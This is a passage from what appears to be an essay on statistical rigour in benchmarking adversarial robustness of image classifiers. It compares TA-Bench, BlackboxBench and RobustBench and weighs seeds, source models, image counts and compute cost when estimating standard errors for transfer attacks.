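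TA-Bench reports the average, best and worst results over the sources, which shows how much the choice of source matters. But that range is not a margin of error for the average. The three strongest combinations of attack techniques leave average accuracies of 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%, and the difference between the first and third amounts to two images per pairing. TA-Bench takes its networks from a public collection and does not retrain them, so differences between architectures partly reflect chance, because each architecture is represented by a single training seed.

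BlackboxBench (Zheng et al., journal version 2025) focuses on the attacks. It runs 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks in one codebase, which removes differences caused by how each research group wrote its code. Each of its 14,950 evaluations is a separate condition, with one attack on one already trained target under particular settings, rather than a repeated measurement.

Zhao and colleagues control the settings of similar attacks more closely. In the current version of their paper, they test 23 attacks against 11 defences, including Google's commercial image service. They describe the results as highly contextual, because the best defence against one attack may not be the best against another. Their advice on evaluation covers iterations, fair settings and how visible the perturbations are, but they do not recommend retraining defences or reporting margins of error.

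*RobustBench* remains the most widely used standard benchmark for robustness, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). It fixes the attack and the images, and it excludes defences that are random at test time. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on four networks and found standard deviations of at most 0.018 points. Different software versions had a larger effect, changing clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points. Square is the only black-box attack in AutoAttack, so the benchmark has no variation between source models, but it also doesn't test transfer attacks. It ranks one trained network per entry and gives no confidence interval to account for the choice of images.

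Testing more attacks can't make up for using too few sources. Wang and colleagues review over a hundred transfer attacks, but their default test uses a single source and 1,000 images.

### Does a leaderboard need seeds?

Someone choosing a downloadable network from a leaderboard doesn't need results from retrained versions, because the network is already fixed. In Bouthillier and colleagues' framework, the test data are then the only remaining source of variation. A leaderboard for transfer attacks would still have to account for the choice of source network.

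However, Croce and colleagues say that their goal is to identify the most successful ideas for training robust networks, which is a claim about methods. In an older copy of their CIFAR-10 ranking, found in *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website, the top two entries score 71.07% and 70.69%. If both figures come from all 10,000 test images, the gap is 38 images. The leading entry comes from a paper on network architecture and the runner-up from one on training with better synthetic images. Even a statistically significant gap between these two networks would not show which idea was better.

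### Cost and smaller designs

Few groups have enough compute to adversarially train a dozen networks. Many papers repeat only the attack, which takes less compute. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), for example, runs its attack with three seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation. This is useful for comparing attacks, but it leaves out the variation between retrained defences.

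Comparing methods on one run each can also mislead. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, based on ordinary accuracy, single-run comparisons missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and found an improvement in about 10% of cases where there was none.

In a transfer test, the most useful addition, another source model, often takes little compute. The researcher computes each perturbation once per source and reuses it on every target. A 20-step attack on 10,000 images takes 200,000 gradient computations, whereas one pass of ten-step adversarial training over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 550,000, and training needs many passes. The *RobustBench* project also offers more than 80 robust networks for download, so researchers can add sources without training them.

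A group with enough compute for eight training runs could train three copies of each defence as targets and one copy of each as a source, then add six public networks as further sources. With the standard deviations in the invented example, the standard error would be 0.44 points. Using five copies of each defence as targets and four sources gives a slightly higher standard error, 0.49 points, and takes twelve training runs if two of the sources are copies of A and B.

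With one network per defence and eight public sources, the standard error is 0.42 points for a claim about those two networks. To make a claim about the methods, the researcher would have to estimate the variation between seeds from similar published experiments. An estimate of 0.2 points raises the standard error to 0.50, but the researcher still couldn't tell whether one of the two training runs was an unusual failure.

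Cutting the number of images saves little in a transfer test. It saves much more under a query attack, where both source terms also disappear from the formula. With 1,000 images, however, the image term in the example rises from 0.1 to 1.0 squared points, so the standard error is at least 1 point, which is too large to rank two similar defences.
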